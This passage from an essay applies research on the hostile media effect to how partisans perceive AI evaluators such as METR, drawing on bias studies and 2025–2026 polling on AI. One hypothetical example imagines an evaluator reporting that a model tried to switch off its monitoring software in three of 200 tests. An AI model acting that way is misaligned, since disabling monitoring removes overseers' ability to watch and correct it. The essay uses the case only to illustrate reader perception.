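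Ariyanto and colleagues tested such beliefs with 212 Muslim and Christian students in Jakarta, Indonesia. All of them read the same article of about 350 words, adapted from a real one, on raids and counter-raids between Muslims and Christians that had killed 51 people. Some saw it under a Muslim newspaper's masthead, some under a Christian newspaper's, and some with no masthead. The researchers then measured perceived bias on a scale from −4 to 4, where 0 meant fair.

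The article seemed to lean against Christians by 0.47 points under the Muslim masthead and against Muslims by 0.25 under the Christian one. The students' expectations of the newspaper, which they had given just before reading, accounted statistically for this difference. Even the 29 students who had never read the newspaper they were asked about expected it to favour its own religion, so they must have relied on the label or on what others had told them. Asking about the newspaper's bias first is a weakness, because the question may itself prompt people to look for bias in the article.

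The masthead shifted Muslim and Christian readers' judgments in the same direction. A shared belief about a source therefore does not produce the hostile media effect, in which the two camps' judgments diverge. Prior beliefs can produce that effect only if each camp believes the source favours the other. This may well be the case with AI, since some people expect METR to be alarmist and others expect it to protect Anthropic.

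Such expectations can spread through conversation. The *Handbook* chapter describes a study of American Republicans, who have long heard conservative leaders complain of liberal bias in the media. Their perceptions of bias were related to those complaints and to discussions with people who agreed with them. If the same happens with AI, the accusations of September 2026 will affect how people read everything METR has published since, including people who had never read its work before. But researchers have not always found that prior beliefs matter. Ariyanto and colleagues mention a Canadian study of newspaper reports on a bombing in Sarajevo, in which general beliefs about the media made no difference. They suggest that Canadian readers had no existing opinion about how their press covered Bosnia.

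### Naive realism and loyalty to a group

None of this fully explains why people who disagree with a report also suspect the people who produced it, as the Beirut students did when each camp inferred that the editors personally opposed its side. One explanation is naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it really is. Lee Ross, one of the psychologists behind the Beirut study, developed the idea with Andrew Ward in the 1990s. Naive realists assume that any reasonable person with the same information would agree with them. When someone doesn't, they conclude that the person is ignorant, irrational or biased. Professional reporters and evaluators are hard to dismiss as ignorant or irrational, so people who disagree with them suspect bias instead.

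Naive realism fits the different-standards process best, because people who treat their opinions as plain fact will see a balanced report as a distortion. It explains less well why the same words look hostile in a newspaper and harmless in an essay, since a naive realist should object to both.

The social-identity account instead explains perceived bias by group loyalty. People get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. A balanced report treats a group and its rivals alike, and members who care about the group take this as a slight. If this is right, then among people with similar opinions, those more attached to the group should see more bias.

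The Indonesian experiment gives this some support. Ariyanto and colleagues asked the students how important their religion was to them, then split each religious group at its median. Strongly attached Christians thought the article leaned 0.63 points against Christians, and strongly attached Muslims thought it leaned 0.30 points against Muslims. Both leanings are small on a scale that extends 4 points each way. The averages for weakly attached Christians and Muslims did not differ significantly. The researchers measured attachment rather than assigning it, so something else about the strongly attached students could explain the result.

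Other findings are mixed. The Canadian study of Bosnian Serbs and Muslims also linked group attachment to perceived hostility, but studies of an election and of college football fans did not. Ariyanto and colleagues suggest that attachment may matter only when the conflict is severe. The *Handbook* chapter cites a 2009 study in which people who identified strongly with a group saw coverage as less favourable, while people with extreme opinions saw it as more favourable. If that holds generally, the readers most likely to call a report on AI hostile would be those who see themselves as members of a camp, and some people with equally extreme opinions but no such loyalty might find the report favourable.

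### Two models that give the same answers

Two simple models illustrate how easily one of these processes can be mistaken for another. Their numbers are made up, and neither model comes from a study. Both models place opinions about AI on a scale from −5 (no AI rules) to +5 (halt AI). A reader's own position is x, and a report's true position is r.

In the contrast model, readers misperceive where the report stands. They see it as farther from their own position than it is, as they might if they classed mixed passages as hostile. The position they perceive, p, is

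p = r + c(r − x)

where c is the strength of the distortion. In the standards model, readers see the report's position correctly but think that a fair report would have been closer to their own view, at kx. The bias they perceive, b, is the distance between the report and that standard:

b = r − kx

Suppose c and k are both 0.3, and a neutral report (r = 0) has two readers, one at +4 who wants AI nearly halted and one at −4 who wants almost no rules. In the contrast model, the reader at +4 places the report at 0 + 0.3 × (0 − 4) = −1.2. In the standards model, the same reader thinks a fair report would be at 0.3 × 4 = +1.2, so they see the neutral report as 1.2 points too low and again place it at −1.2. The reader at −4 places it at +1.2 in both models.

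| Report | Reader | Contrast model | Standards model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (r = 0) | +4 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Neutral (r = 0) | −4 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| In favour of rules (r = 2) | +4 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| In favour of rules (r = 2) | −4 | +3.8 | +3.2 |

In both models, the neutral report produces the absolute hostile media effect and the report at +2 produces the relative effect.

For the neutral report, an experimenter cannot tell from ratings of bias whether a reader misperceived the text or perceived it correctly and wanted something else. The models give different numbers for the slanted report, but an experimenter rarely knows exactly how slanted a report is. If the true position were 2.6 instead of 2, the standards model would give +1.4 and +3.8, exactly what the contrast model gives for a report at 2.

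A better way to distinguish the standards model from the contrast model is to ask readers where the report stands. Under the standards model, opposing readers would agree on this and disagree only about whether the report's position is fair, whereas under the contrast model they would disagree about the position itself. This is why Vallone and colleagues asked students to estimate the share of favourable references, and why Schmitt and co-authors had readers classify the story's content.

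### When the same text looks friendly

Before the Beirut study, psychologists knew that partisans could make the opposite mistake, biased assimilation, in which people read mixed evidence as support for what they already believe. Vallone and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same mixed evidence from two studies on whether it deters crime. Participants accepted the findings they liked at face value and looked for flaws in the ones they disliked, and the two camps ended up farther apart.

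Vallone and colleagues thought that biased assimilation could help cause the hostile media effect. People who have spent years accepting evidence for their side and finding fault with the rest will believe that nearly all the good evidence supports them. A broadcast that gives each side half its time then looks to them like a badly chosen sample of the evidence. In the standards model, years of biased assimilation move a reader's idea of a fair report away from zero.

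That explains how one person can have both biases, but it doesn't predict which one a given text will trigger. Gunther and Schmitt (2004) investigated this in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, using a text about genetically modified food. According to UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, the participants included researchers who favoured biotechnology and members of a food cooperative who opposed modified crops. Everyone read the same information, but some believed it came from a national newspaper and others from a college student's essay. Neutral readers described the news article as fair.

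Partisans who thought they were reading a newspaper saw the text as biased against them. Those who thought they were reading an essay did not, and on some measures each side thought the essay favoured its own view. In the contrast model, this reversal corresponds to a negative c. With c = −0.3, the reader at +4 places a neutral text at +1.2 and the reader at −4 places it at −1.2. The standards model can only match this if k is negative too, which would mean that readers think a fair text ought to favour their opponents. This makes it hard to explain all the results by different standards alone.

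However, a newspaper article has a larger reach than a student essay, and it also has a professional author. In 2006, Gunther and Liebhart varied the author and the size of the audience independently. Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, report that partisans saw more hostility in a text by a journalist than in one by a student, and more when the audience was large than when it was small. Gunther and Liebhart acknowledged that partisans may simply have trusted the student more.

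The usual explanation for why reach matters is that it changes people's aims in reading. Readers of an obscure text think mainly about their own opinion and look for whatever supports it, but when they believe that many others will see a text, they worry about how it will affect those people and watch for anything that could mislead them. Some of the evidence in the *Handbook* chapter fits this well. Partisans saw a national newspaper less favourably than a regional one. In one election campaign, perceptions of hostility weakened as the race became less competitive, perhaps because people who are confident of the result have less reason to worry about what voters read. Reach made no difference to people without strong views, who have no side to protect.

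Partisans may be wrong about how easily others are swayed. *Hostile Media Perceptions* (Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther, 2002) describes a 1989 study by Perloff. Partisans had expected footage of the war in Lebanon to turn viewers against their side. Perloff showed the same kind of footage to neutral students, and their attitudes to Israel and to the Palestine Liberation Organization did not change.

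Christen and colleagues' own experiment also complicates the explanation. After the 1997 strike at UPS, they gave 84 of its managers and 51 members of the Teamsters union an article that presented both sides about equally. The managers thought it favoured the union, and the union members thought it favoured the company. Yet both groups' estimates of public support followed their own opinions of the strike. If they had felt that the article was turning the public against them, one would expect them to think the public had become less friendly. People who believe that most of the public is with them now may still fear that an article will do damage later, but the result shows that perceived bias does not automatically make partisans feel outnumbered.

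*In the Eye of the Beholder*, the experiment with photographs of Israel and Palestine, fits the theory less well, because its participants saw the same bias whether the supposed audience was large or small. On balance, the context in which people read a text clearly can change how hostile it looks, but it is less clear that audience size alone does so reliably. In most of the evidence, the reader's trust in the author may have changed along with the audience size.

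### Stories credited to an algorithm

Partisans who suspect a writer's motives might be calmer about a story that no person wrote if they assume that a machine has no political views and must therefore be objective. Researchers call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes two preregistered experiments from autumn 2022, with 408 and 789 American participants. They all read an article on gun regulation, supposedly from *USA Today*, that gave three arguments for stricter rules and three against. The byline named a journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI system called JAMIE, or both. With the AI byline, participants were less inclined to think the author was against their side. The difference was 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, or about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations.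 The joint byline made no significant difference overall.

These results call for some caution. In each experiment, the researchers dropped about a fifth of the participants for failing a check on the byline, so the effect applies to people who noticed the byline. The average score was also below the middle of the scale in both experiments, so there was not much hostility to reduce.

The researchers had expected the AI byline to work best on people who like AI, but they report that it worked only on people with negative or moderate views of it. They suggest that the quality of the writing pleasantly surprised these readers. However, the scale as printed gives low scores to people who agree that AI will benefit humankind. Unless the researchers reversed the scores before the analysis, the effect was strongest among people who like AI, as predicted.

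Jia and Liu found no such benefit. In January 2021, they asked 511 Americans to rate the bias of 15 headlines about Donald Trump, from −5 (strongly against him) to +5 (strongly in his favour). The participants believed the headlines were by a reporter, an algorithm or both.

| Headlines | Reporter: Trump's opponents | Reporter: Trump's supporters | Algorithm: Trump's opponents | Algorithm: Trump's supporters |
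|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | −1.98 | −2.91 | −1.95 | −3.02 |
| Neutral | +0.38 | −0.10 | +0.51 | −0.37 |
| In favour of Trump | +1.40 | +1.22 | +1.51 | +0.73 |

Each pair of averages shows the familiar pattern, in which supporters think a headline treats Trump less kindly than opponents do. The gap between the camps was, if anything, slightly larger for the algorithm than for the reporter, though not significantly so for the slanted headlines. In both models above, the gap stays the same however slanted the report is, but in these real ratings it varied. For headlines by a reporter, it was 0.93 when the headlines were against Trump, 0.48 when they were neutral and 0.18 when they were in his favour. Some of this variation may come from the headlines' topics, which were not always the same.

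The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because one comes from a full article with arguments on both sides and the other from single headlines, some of which a language model had rewritten clumsily. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) suggests that people may believe a source is impartial without wanting to rely on it, since its participants thought AI journalists were less biased but trusted human journalists more.

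The favourable results may not apply to reports on AI safety. An algorithm appears to have no stake in gun control or Trump, but in a dispute about whether AI is dangerous, readers could think it has one, or suspect the company that built it. The experiments on those topics also took place before most people had used a chatbot.

### One evaluation, read twice

To see how these processes might combine, suppose an evaluator summarizes its work on an AI model: "In 200 tests, the model tried to switch off its monitoring software three times. It failed each time. We rate the current risk as low." The summary first appears in a technical note that seems meant for a few hundred specialists, and the readers at +4 and −4 from the earlier illustration both see it there.

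The reader who wants AI nearly halted notices the three attempts and thinks they confirm that models resist control. This reader gives the low rating little weight because it covers only the current model. The reader who wants almost no rules notices that every attempt failed and that 197 tests went smoothly. Both readers think the note supports their view, as happens in biased assimilation.

The next day, a newspaper prints the same three sentences as its front-page headline. The reader at +4 now imagines millions of people stopping at the word "low" and deciding there is nothing to worry about. The reader at −4 imagines the same people stopping at "tried to switch off its monitoring software" and demanding a ban. Each thinks the summary will help the other side.

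An experimenter could learn more by asking both readers to label the three sentences. If the reader at +4 labels "It failed each time" as reassurance from the industry's side, and the reader at −4 labels it as a hint that the model might succeed next time, they are categorising it differently. If they agree on the labels and still complain, they are probably applying different standards. The reader at +4 may think the evaluator had too little access to give any rating, and the reader at −4 may think three failures in an artificial test did not deserve a front page.

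Some of what readers perceive is real. By putting the summary on the front page, the newspaper implies that the findings are important, which the technical note did not do. A reader who objects to that editorial decision may be right, but should not blame the evaluator for it.

Evaluators cannot count on readers taking a technical note more calmly either, because the reach that matters is the audience readers expect it to have. ABC News covered the assessment of Anthropic that METR released in November 2026, two months after those accusations, so partisans who open another METR report have reason to expect that it will make the news too.

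## From journalists to police, platforms and pollsters

A newspaper mostly reports what other people have found, whereas an evaluator such as METR produces its own findings and judges what they mean. That makes METR more like a referee than a journalist. Almost all the experiments so far have used news, so they are a good guide to how partisans see evaluators only if partisans react similarly to any body that ought to favour neither side.

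Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2017) argue in *The Politics behind Perceptions of Political Bias* that partisans see bias in neutrality-bound third parties. These are people or bodies that the public expects to favour neither side, but whose actions can help one side win. Examples include journalists, judges, police forces, professors and sports referees.

### A theory of perceived threat

The theory has four stages. First, the third party does or says something. Partisans then assess, mostly without realising it, how much this threatens their group. Based on that assessment, they judge the action to be biased against them, neutral or biased in their favour. Finally, they react. *When do we care about political neutrality* documents that they treat a bias that hurts their side as more serious than one that helps it.

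People with no stake in a dispute just ask which side an action favours. Partisans also ask what it could do to them, and the answer depends mainly on three things:

- slant, or which side the action seems to favour, compared with what the partisan thinks it should have favoured;
- group status, or how much public support and prestige the partisan's side has at the time;
- impact, or how many people the action will reach and how much it could change.

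A mildly unwelcome report published just before a close vote could seem more biased than a very unwelcome one that nobody reads.

The best evidence for the role of status comes from an experiment by Hartmann and Tanis, which Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan describe. Participants all read the same article, but those who learned that their side had almost no public support thought it was biased against them, while those who learned that their side had overwhelming support thought it was neutral. Insecurity alone therefore seems to have made the article look biased. Similarly, Lee found in 2012 that readers thought a news story was less hostile when the comments posted with it matched their politics, though only if they cared a lot about the issue. Lee's result is harder to interpret because such comments suggest both that the readers' side is popular and that the story has done it little harm.

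The theory also offers a different explanation of why reach matters. The researchers who ran the reach experiments credit selective categorisation, but Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan object that participants classified the content only after rating how biased it was. Participants who had already called an article biased may have labelled its passages to match. This weakens the case for selective categorisation, although it doesn't show that threat is the right explanation.

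If the theory is correct, partisans may not be making a mistake. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan hesitate to call the hostile media effect a perceptual bias, because partisans may see a text accurately but count the danger it poses to their group as part of its unfairness. They also think most accusations are sincere, partly because partisans sometimes admit that a report favours them, and partly because unfavourable articles measurably raise people's stress. But even a sincere accusation is poor evidence about bias if the accuser is judging whether the text will hurt their group.

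The theory applies only where people expect neutrality, so it fits evaluators better than communicators. People don't expect a campaigner against AI to give both sides equal weight, and calling a campaigner one-sided is often accurate. But a scientist or official who claims to be summarising the evidence could provoke the same reaction as an evaluator.

### The attorney general, the police and Facebook

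Yair then tested the theory on institutions other than the news that people expect to be neutral. Yair called this extension of the hostile media effect the "hostile mediator phenomenon" and published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2021. Yair's *Rightists and leftists agree* summarises the Israeli part of the work for general readers.

Avichai Mandelblit, then Israel's attorney general, had to decide whether to prosecute Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister. Yair surveyed 1,932 Israelis a few days before the April 2019 election and 1,201 more shortly before the next election that September. Both surveys asked whether Mandelblit was biased in favour of Netanyahu, biased against him or neutral. Left-wing voters tended to say that Mandelblit was biased in favour of Netanyahu, as did centrist voters to a slightly lesser extent. Right-wing voters tended to say that he was biased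 against Netanyahu. A third survey, with 1,031 respondents in October 2020, found the same division over the police.

Another study, of 2,172 Americans, found that both Democrats and Republicans thought Facebook was biased against their side. In a preregistered experiment, Yair also found that information threatening participants' own group made them more likely to see hostile bias.

These results show that partisans can disagree about a prosecutor or a technology company in the same way they disagree about a news report. They are weaker evidence that the disagreement is irrational. The students in the Beirut study all watched the same tape, but Mandelblit made many decisions, and each camp could point to some that hurt it. He announced plans to indict Netanyahu weeks before the April election, which angered the right. He had also declined to investigate Netanyahu in two other suspected corruption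 cases, and he later postponed a hearing until after the September election, which angered the left. People who remembered different decisions could reach opposite conclusions without misjudging any of them.

The experiment has a related problem, because learning that an institution may harm their side gives people a new reason to feel threatened and perhaps also a new reason to think the institution is biased. Hartmann and Tanis's experiment separates the two better, because a group's popularity is not evidence of how fairly an article treats it. Together, the experiments make it likely that threat is one cause of perceived bias, but they do not show how much of the anger at Mandelblit came from threat.

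### Six professions in five countries

The broadest test outside the news media is *Citizen perceptions of ideological bias in public service institutions* (van Elsas, Sipma and Meijers, 2025). In spring 2022, they surveyed people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. Respondents placed six professions on a scale from 0 (left-wing) to 10 (right-wing), with 5 as neutral. About half saw at least some political leaning in most of the professions.

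Across all countries and professions, left-wing respondents placed the professionals 0.23 points further right than centrists did, and right-wing respondents placed them 0.17 points further left. Each group therefore tended to see the professionals as belonging to the other side, but the gap between the groups was only 0.4 points on an eleven-point scale, compared with 3.8 points on a nine-point scale in the Beirut study. One reason for the difference is that van Elsas and colleagues surveyed the general public rather than committed partisans. The gap was widest among people with a strong interest in politics and disappeared among those with no interest.

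The average also hides large differences between professions:

| Profession | How left-wing and right-wing respondents differed |
|---|---|
| Judges and civil servants | Each camp placed them nearer the opposing side than centrists did |
| Journalists | Right-wing and centrist respondents saw them as more left-wing than left-wing respondents did |
| Police officers | Left-wing respondents saw them as more right-wing; right-wing respondents agreed with centrists |
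| Schoolteachers | Both camps saw them as more left-wing than centrists did |
| Scientists | Each camp placed them nearer its own side |

The result for scientists is the most interesting one for AI, because evaluators do a kind of science. Respondents also called scientists neutral more often than any other profession, at 61 per cent. Van Elsas and colleagues suggest that science may be less politicised than the other professions, or that people think scientists are on their side. Technical experts therefore do not automatically look hostile to both camps. If METR does, its place in the dispute is a more likely reason than the technical nature of its work.

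The survey asked about the political views of people in each profession, not whether they do their jobs unfairly. A respondent could think most police officers vote for the right and still trust them to investigate a burglary.

### When only one side complains

Fact-checkers, who publish rulings on whether public claims are true, are like the police in that mainly one camp distrusts them. In a Pew Research Center (2019) survey, 70 per cent of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats. This differs from the hostile media effect in the Beirut study because most Democrats did not say fact-checkers were biased.

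The Republicans' suspicion could be correct. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) tested part of it in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* by counting how often fact-checkers examined each member of Congress between 2018 and 2021. The fact-checkers did not examine Republicans more often than Democrats. This is evidence against bias in choosing whom to check, but it cannot show whether the rulings were fair.

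In an experiment with 216 people, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) found that warnings from partisan fact-checkers could also correct false political beliefs (*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*).

Israel Hayom's *Are supreme court justices impartial depends on whom you ask* (2022) reported on an annual survey of trust in Israel's institutions. Among people who had been involved with the legal system, 40 per cent of right-wing respondents said the judge's ruling had been unfair, compared with 12 per cent of left-wing respondents. They were judging different cases, so the gap could partly reflect who had won. People on the left could evidently distrust one official while trusting the institution around him. Most of them thought the state prosecutors were professional, although only two years earlier left-wing voters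 had tended to think that Mandelblit favoured Netanyahu.

An earlier study by Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggests why some complaints come from only one side. Students reported more political bias in their professors the further they thought the professors' views were from their own, but only when they thought the professors stood to their left. The researchers explain this by saying that people see academia as mostly left-wing, so only a professor to the student's left seems like part of a larger threat. By the same reasoning, when nearly everyone agrees which way an institution leans, only people on the other side have much to fear from it. This fits the police, whom respondents in all five European countries placed on the right. Judges are a partial exception, since respondents placed them somewhat to the right overall, but right-wing respondents still thought them more left-wing than centrists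 did.

An institution can also gain a reputation for bias through its own actions. In Poland, respondents' own politics had no effect on which way they thought the professions leaned. On average they placed civil servants on the right, at a time when the right-wing government was trying to take control of the civil service. Van Elsas and colleagues think Poles may have been noticing a real bias, but they add that "left" and "right" have less stable meanings in Poland.

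### People who think a survey is biased

Survey researchers have less power than any of these institutions but face the same accusation. In *Your Survey is Biased*, Mayer (2019) reports that in every survey on energy or natural resources, a few people on each side volunteered that the questions were slanted against them. Mayer therefore ended a 2017 survey of local officials in Colorado and Utah by asking the 300 respondents whether the survey itself was biased. In response, 4.5 per cent said "definitely" and 31.9 per cent said "probably".

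The correlation between calling the survey biased and being a Republican was just 0.037, but this doesn't rule out a political influence. Mayer didn't ask which side the survey favoured, and the correlation would also have been close to zero if Republicans and their opponents had been equally likely to think it favoured the other side.

Of the 68 people who gave a written explanation, 17 per cent complained of political bias, including one who wrote that "universities are run by leftists", and five thought the survey favoured fossil fuels. But 40 per cent objected to the format, saying that the answers on offer left something out, or that they could not choose more than one or explain themselves. Many people who call something biased apparently mean that it gave them no way to express what they think. Only 14 per cent of the officials Mayer contacted completed the survey, so those most suspicious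 of researchers may never have reached the question.

Some complaints about AI evaluators could be of this kind. Someone worried about job losses or surveillance will find nothing about either in a METR report on whether a model might sabotage its developer. They may call the report biased when the actual problem is that it covers a different topic.

### How an AI evaluator compares

None of these studies covers a body quite like METR, so applying them to AI requires some extrapolation. The most relevant features seem to be how much power the body has, whether outsiders can check its judgements, who chooses it, and whether it declares a winner.

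| Body | Power over outcomes | Can outsiders check its judgements? | Who chooses it | Do its verdicts name a winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Can investigate and prosecute | Partly | The government | Often |
| Fact-checker | Can damage reputations | Usually, from public sources | Itself, or a news organisation | Yes, on each claim |
| Facebook | Controls what users can post and see | Hardly | Its owners | Sometimes |
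| Survey researcher | Little | They can read the questions | Itself, or a funder | No |
| AI evaluator such as METR | Can publish and advise | Hardly, since the evidence is technical and partly redacted | The company under assessment invites it | Rarely |

METR has much less power than an attorney general. It cannot prosecute anyone, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. But partisans react to the influence they expect a body to have, so people who want faster development and believe, like Bass, that alarming findings lead to more oversight still have reason to feel threatened by METR. They would have more reason if companies carried out Amodei's plan, because an evaluator's findings could then help slow a company down.

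People who want AI slowed down may see METR as a threat because it lacks power. Gyges objected to Amodei's comparison of METR with a banking supervisor. Legislators who accept that comparison may see less need for a real regulator. The four-stage theory does not explain this well, because it assumes that less influential bodies are less threatening. To explain Gyges's objection, it would have to account for the stronger oversight that a weak evaluator might replace.

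Opacity probably matters because readers who cannot check the evidence tend to judge the source instead. Redactions also let people who fear AI imagine that the hidden passages describe dangers, while people who think the fears are exaggerated can imagine that the hidden evidence is thin. However, opacity is not one of the theory's three sources of threat, and the European results for scientists suggest that people often trust work they cannot check.

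METR may differ most from the others in who chooses it. When a government appoints an official, people usually know which side the government is on. Anthropic invited METR, but the two camps disagree about which side Anthropic is on. Trump's allies see it as the company of the "doomers", while some people who want AI slowed down see it as racing to build what they fear. Both camps can therefore conclude from the same invitation that METR works for their opponents. An evaluator chosen by a government might still be seen as biased, but the complaints would be more likely to come from one side.

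Verdicts that name a winner also tend to produce complaints from one side. In 2000, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Bush v. Gore* helped George W. Bush win the presidency. In a poll cited by Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 88 per cent of Bush's supporters thought the ruling was fair and 78 per cent of Gore's thought it was unfair. METR's reports are rarely so clear, so each camp can usually find something in them to object to.

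If METR began to issue simple verdicts, the pattern of complaints would probably change. A verdict of "unsafe to release" would anger people who want faster development, and "safe to release" would anger people who want AI slowed down, but each time the other camp would have little reason to object. This might not help METR much over time, because after several verdicts in each direction both camps would have a list of grievances, as Israelis did with Mandelblit.

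Group status is harder to apply, because both camps have reasons to feel insecure. The president supports those who want faster development, but in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest, but did not test, that a group with a safe lead may become defensive when it fears losing it. Those who want AI slowed down won the companies' endorsement but no binding limits. Both camps could therefore see a threat in the same METR report. In the European surveys, however, people with no interest in politics showed no sign of hostile perception, so the number who would react to METR this way depends on how many feel they have a side in the dispute over AI.

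## How partisan opinion about AI is

The hostile media effect depends on an audience with strong, opposing views. It can disappear without one, as it did when Vallone and colleagues tested lukewarm supporters of Carter and Reagan after the 1980 election. Democrats and Republicans might form such an audience by taking opposite sides on AI, as they have on climate change. But the opposing camps might also each include people from both parties, and most surveys would miss them because pollsters usually sort people by party or ideology.

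### Views of AI scientists up to 2025

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. It uses surveys of a national probability panel by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. A polling firm picks the panel's members at random. Between 1,500 and 1,750 adults answered each survey. Respondents rated climate scientists in November 2023, and the other two groups in February 2024 and February 2025.

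Respondents judged each group on 13 statements, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which higher scores are more favourable. The statements belong to five factors:

- credibility, or whether the scientists are competent, trustworthy and share the respondent's values;
- prudence, which includes not cutting corners and not causing unintended consequences;
- unbiasedness, or whether they keep their biases out of their work;
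- self-correction, or whether they catch mistakes, prevent fraud and take responsibility;
- benefit, or whether their work helps the country and the respondent.

AI scientists had the worst ratings overall, and their scores did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025.

| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
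| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Overall gap between liberals and conservatives | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Variation in ratings explained by ideology | 2% | 17% | 31% |

Fear of unintended consequences lowered the overall score the most. But Americans also thought AI scientists were more biased than other scientists, a year and a half before officials in Washington began attacking the "doomers".

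This suspicion had little to do with politics. Liberals rated all three groups higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI scientists was about a fifth of the gap for climate scientists, and it had shrunk from 0.48 the year before. Ideology correlated with ratings at about 0.14 for AI scientists and 0.56 for climate scientists. People's choice of news outlets also mattered less for AI scientists. Together, ideology and news habits explained 49 per cent of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and only 7 per cent for AI scientists. Walter concluded in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that "AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet".

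However, "AI scientists" is a broad label. One respondent may picture an engineer building chatbots, and another Geoffrey Hinton warning about them. Two people could give the same low score, one because they think the field is reckless and the other because they think it is alarmist. The study is good evidence that liberals and conservatives did not disagree much about AI scientists in early 2025, but weaker evidence on whether there were opposing camps within each group.

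### Concern about AI

Republicans and Democrats have already switched once on which party is more worried about AI. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell the Pew Research Center that AI made them more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 and 51 per cent, according to Pew's text as reprinted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In June 2026, more Democrats than Republicans (61 against 47 per cent) worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

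Democrats may have become more worried because a Republican president was promoting AI, though none of these polls can establish the cause. Either way, if the parties can swap opinions within a few years, those opinions probably aren't yet part of what it means to be a Democrat or a Republican.

The parties still differed in October 2026. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that 63 per cent of Democrats, 58 per cent of independents and 47 per cent of Republicans thought AI was bad for society. Forty per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. But majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

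Party affiliation is a fairly weak predictor of pessimism about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, in which 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years. The difference by age was larger, with 47 per cent of people under 30 and 30 per cent of those over 65 expecting a negative effect. The widest gap was between people who had not used AI in the past month (54 per cent) and heavy users (29 per cent).

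Strong opinions were also mostly negative. Of all respondents, 21 per cent expected a very negative impact and 8 per cent a very positive one, while 35 per cent thought the good and bad would be about equal. Even among Republicans, more people expected a very negative impact (19 per cent) than a very positive one (11 per cent). Many people had not settled on an answer. When the centre asked the same people again about four months later, the correlation between their two answers was 0.64.

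Americans are taking more interest in AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked them to name the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. Seven per cent named AI in December 2025, 16 per cent in September 2026 and 21 per cent in early October. By comparison, 61 per cent named inflation and the cost of living.

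### Support for rules

Many Republicans evidently want AI regulated without fearing extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Concern about jobs is a more likely reason than fear of extinction, since 84 per cent of all voters polled called AI a threat to American workers.

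In Navigator's poll, 66 per cent of people wanted more regulation of AI, including 74 per cent of Democrats, 56 per cent of independents and 61 per cent of Republicans. Only 12 per cent wanted less. Navigator is aligned with the Democrats, but its figure for Republicans matches the one from Reuters/Ipsos, which has no party ties. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from Rasmussen Reports, whose polling leans conservative, also found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards. The institute focuses on the risks of advanced AI, but its result is less suspect because the other polls found much the same.

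A Quinnipiac University poll in late September came closest to asking about evaluation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that a vast majority would require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development. It also reported that 91 per cent thought it important for the country to set up AI guardrails. The story has no party breakdown, but agreement this wide limits how far the parties could have differed. If Republicans were a third of the sample and made up all of the other 9 per cent, 73 per cent of Republicans would still have called guardrails important.

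Annenberg's survey shows more precisely where the parties differ, because it asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In the summer of 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said too little. Almost equal shares, 8 and 9 per cent, said too much. The parties differed mainly because more Republicans said "about the right amount" (31 per cent, against 12 per cent of Democrats). Few Republican voters therefore share the opposition to AI rules that some in the White House have loudly voiced.

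The parties divide much more sharply when a question mentions the president. *Trump and AI* (2026), an unsigned online poll, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. In the poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans said safety mattered more to them in AI than innovation, a gap of 7 points. The gap grew to 36 points on Trump's handling of AI policy, with 4 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans approving. Even so, 42 per cent of Republicans were unsure about his AI policy, although almost none were unsure about his performance as president.

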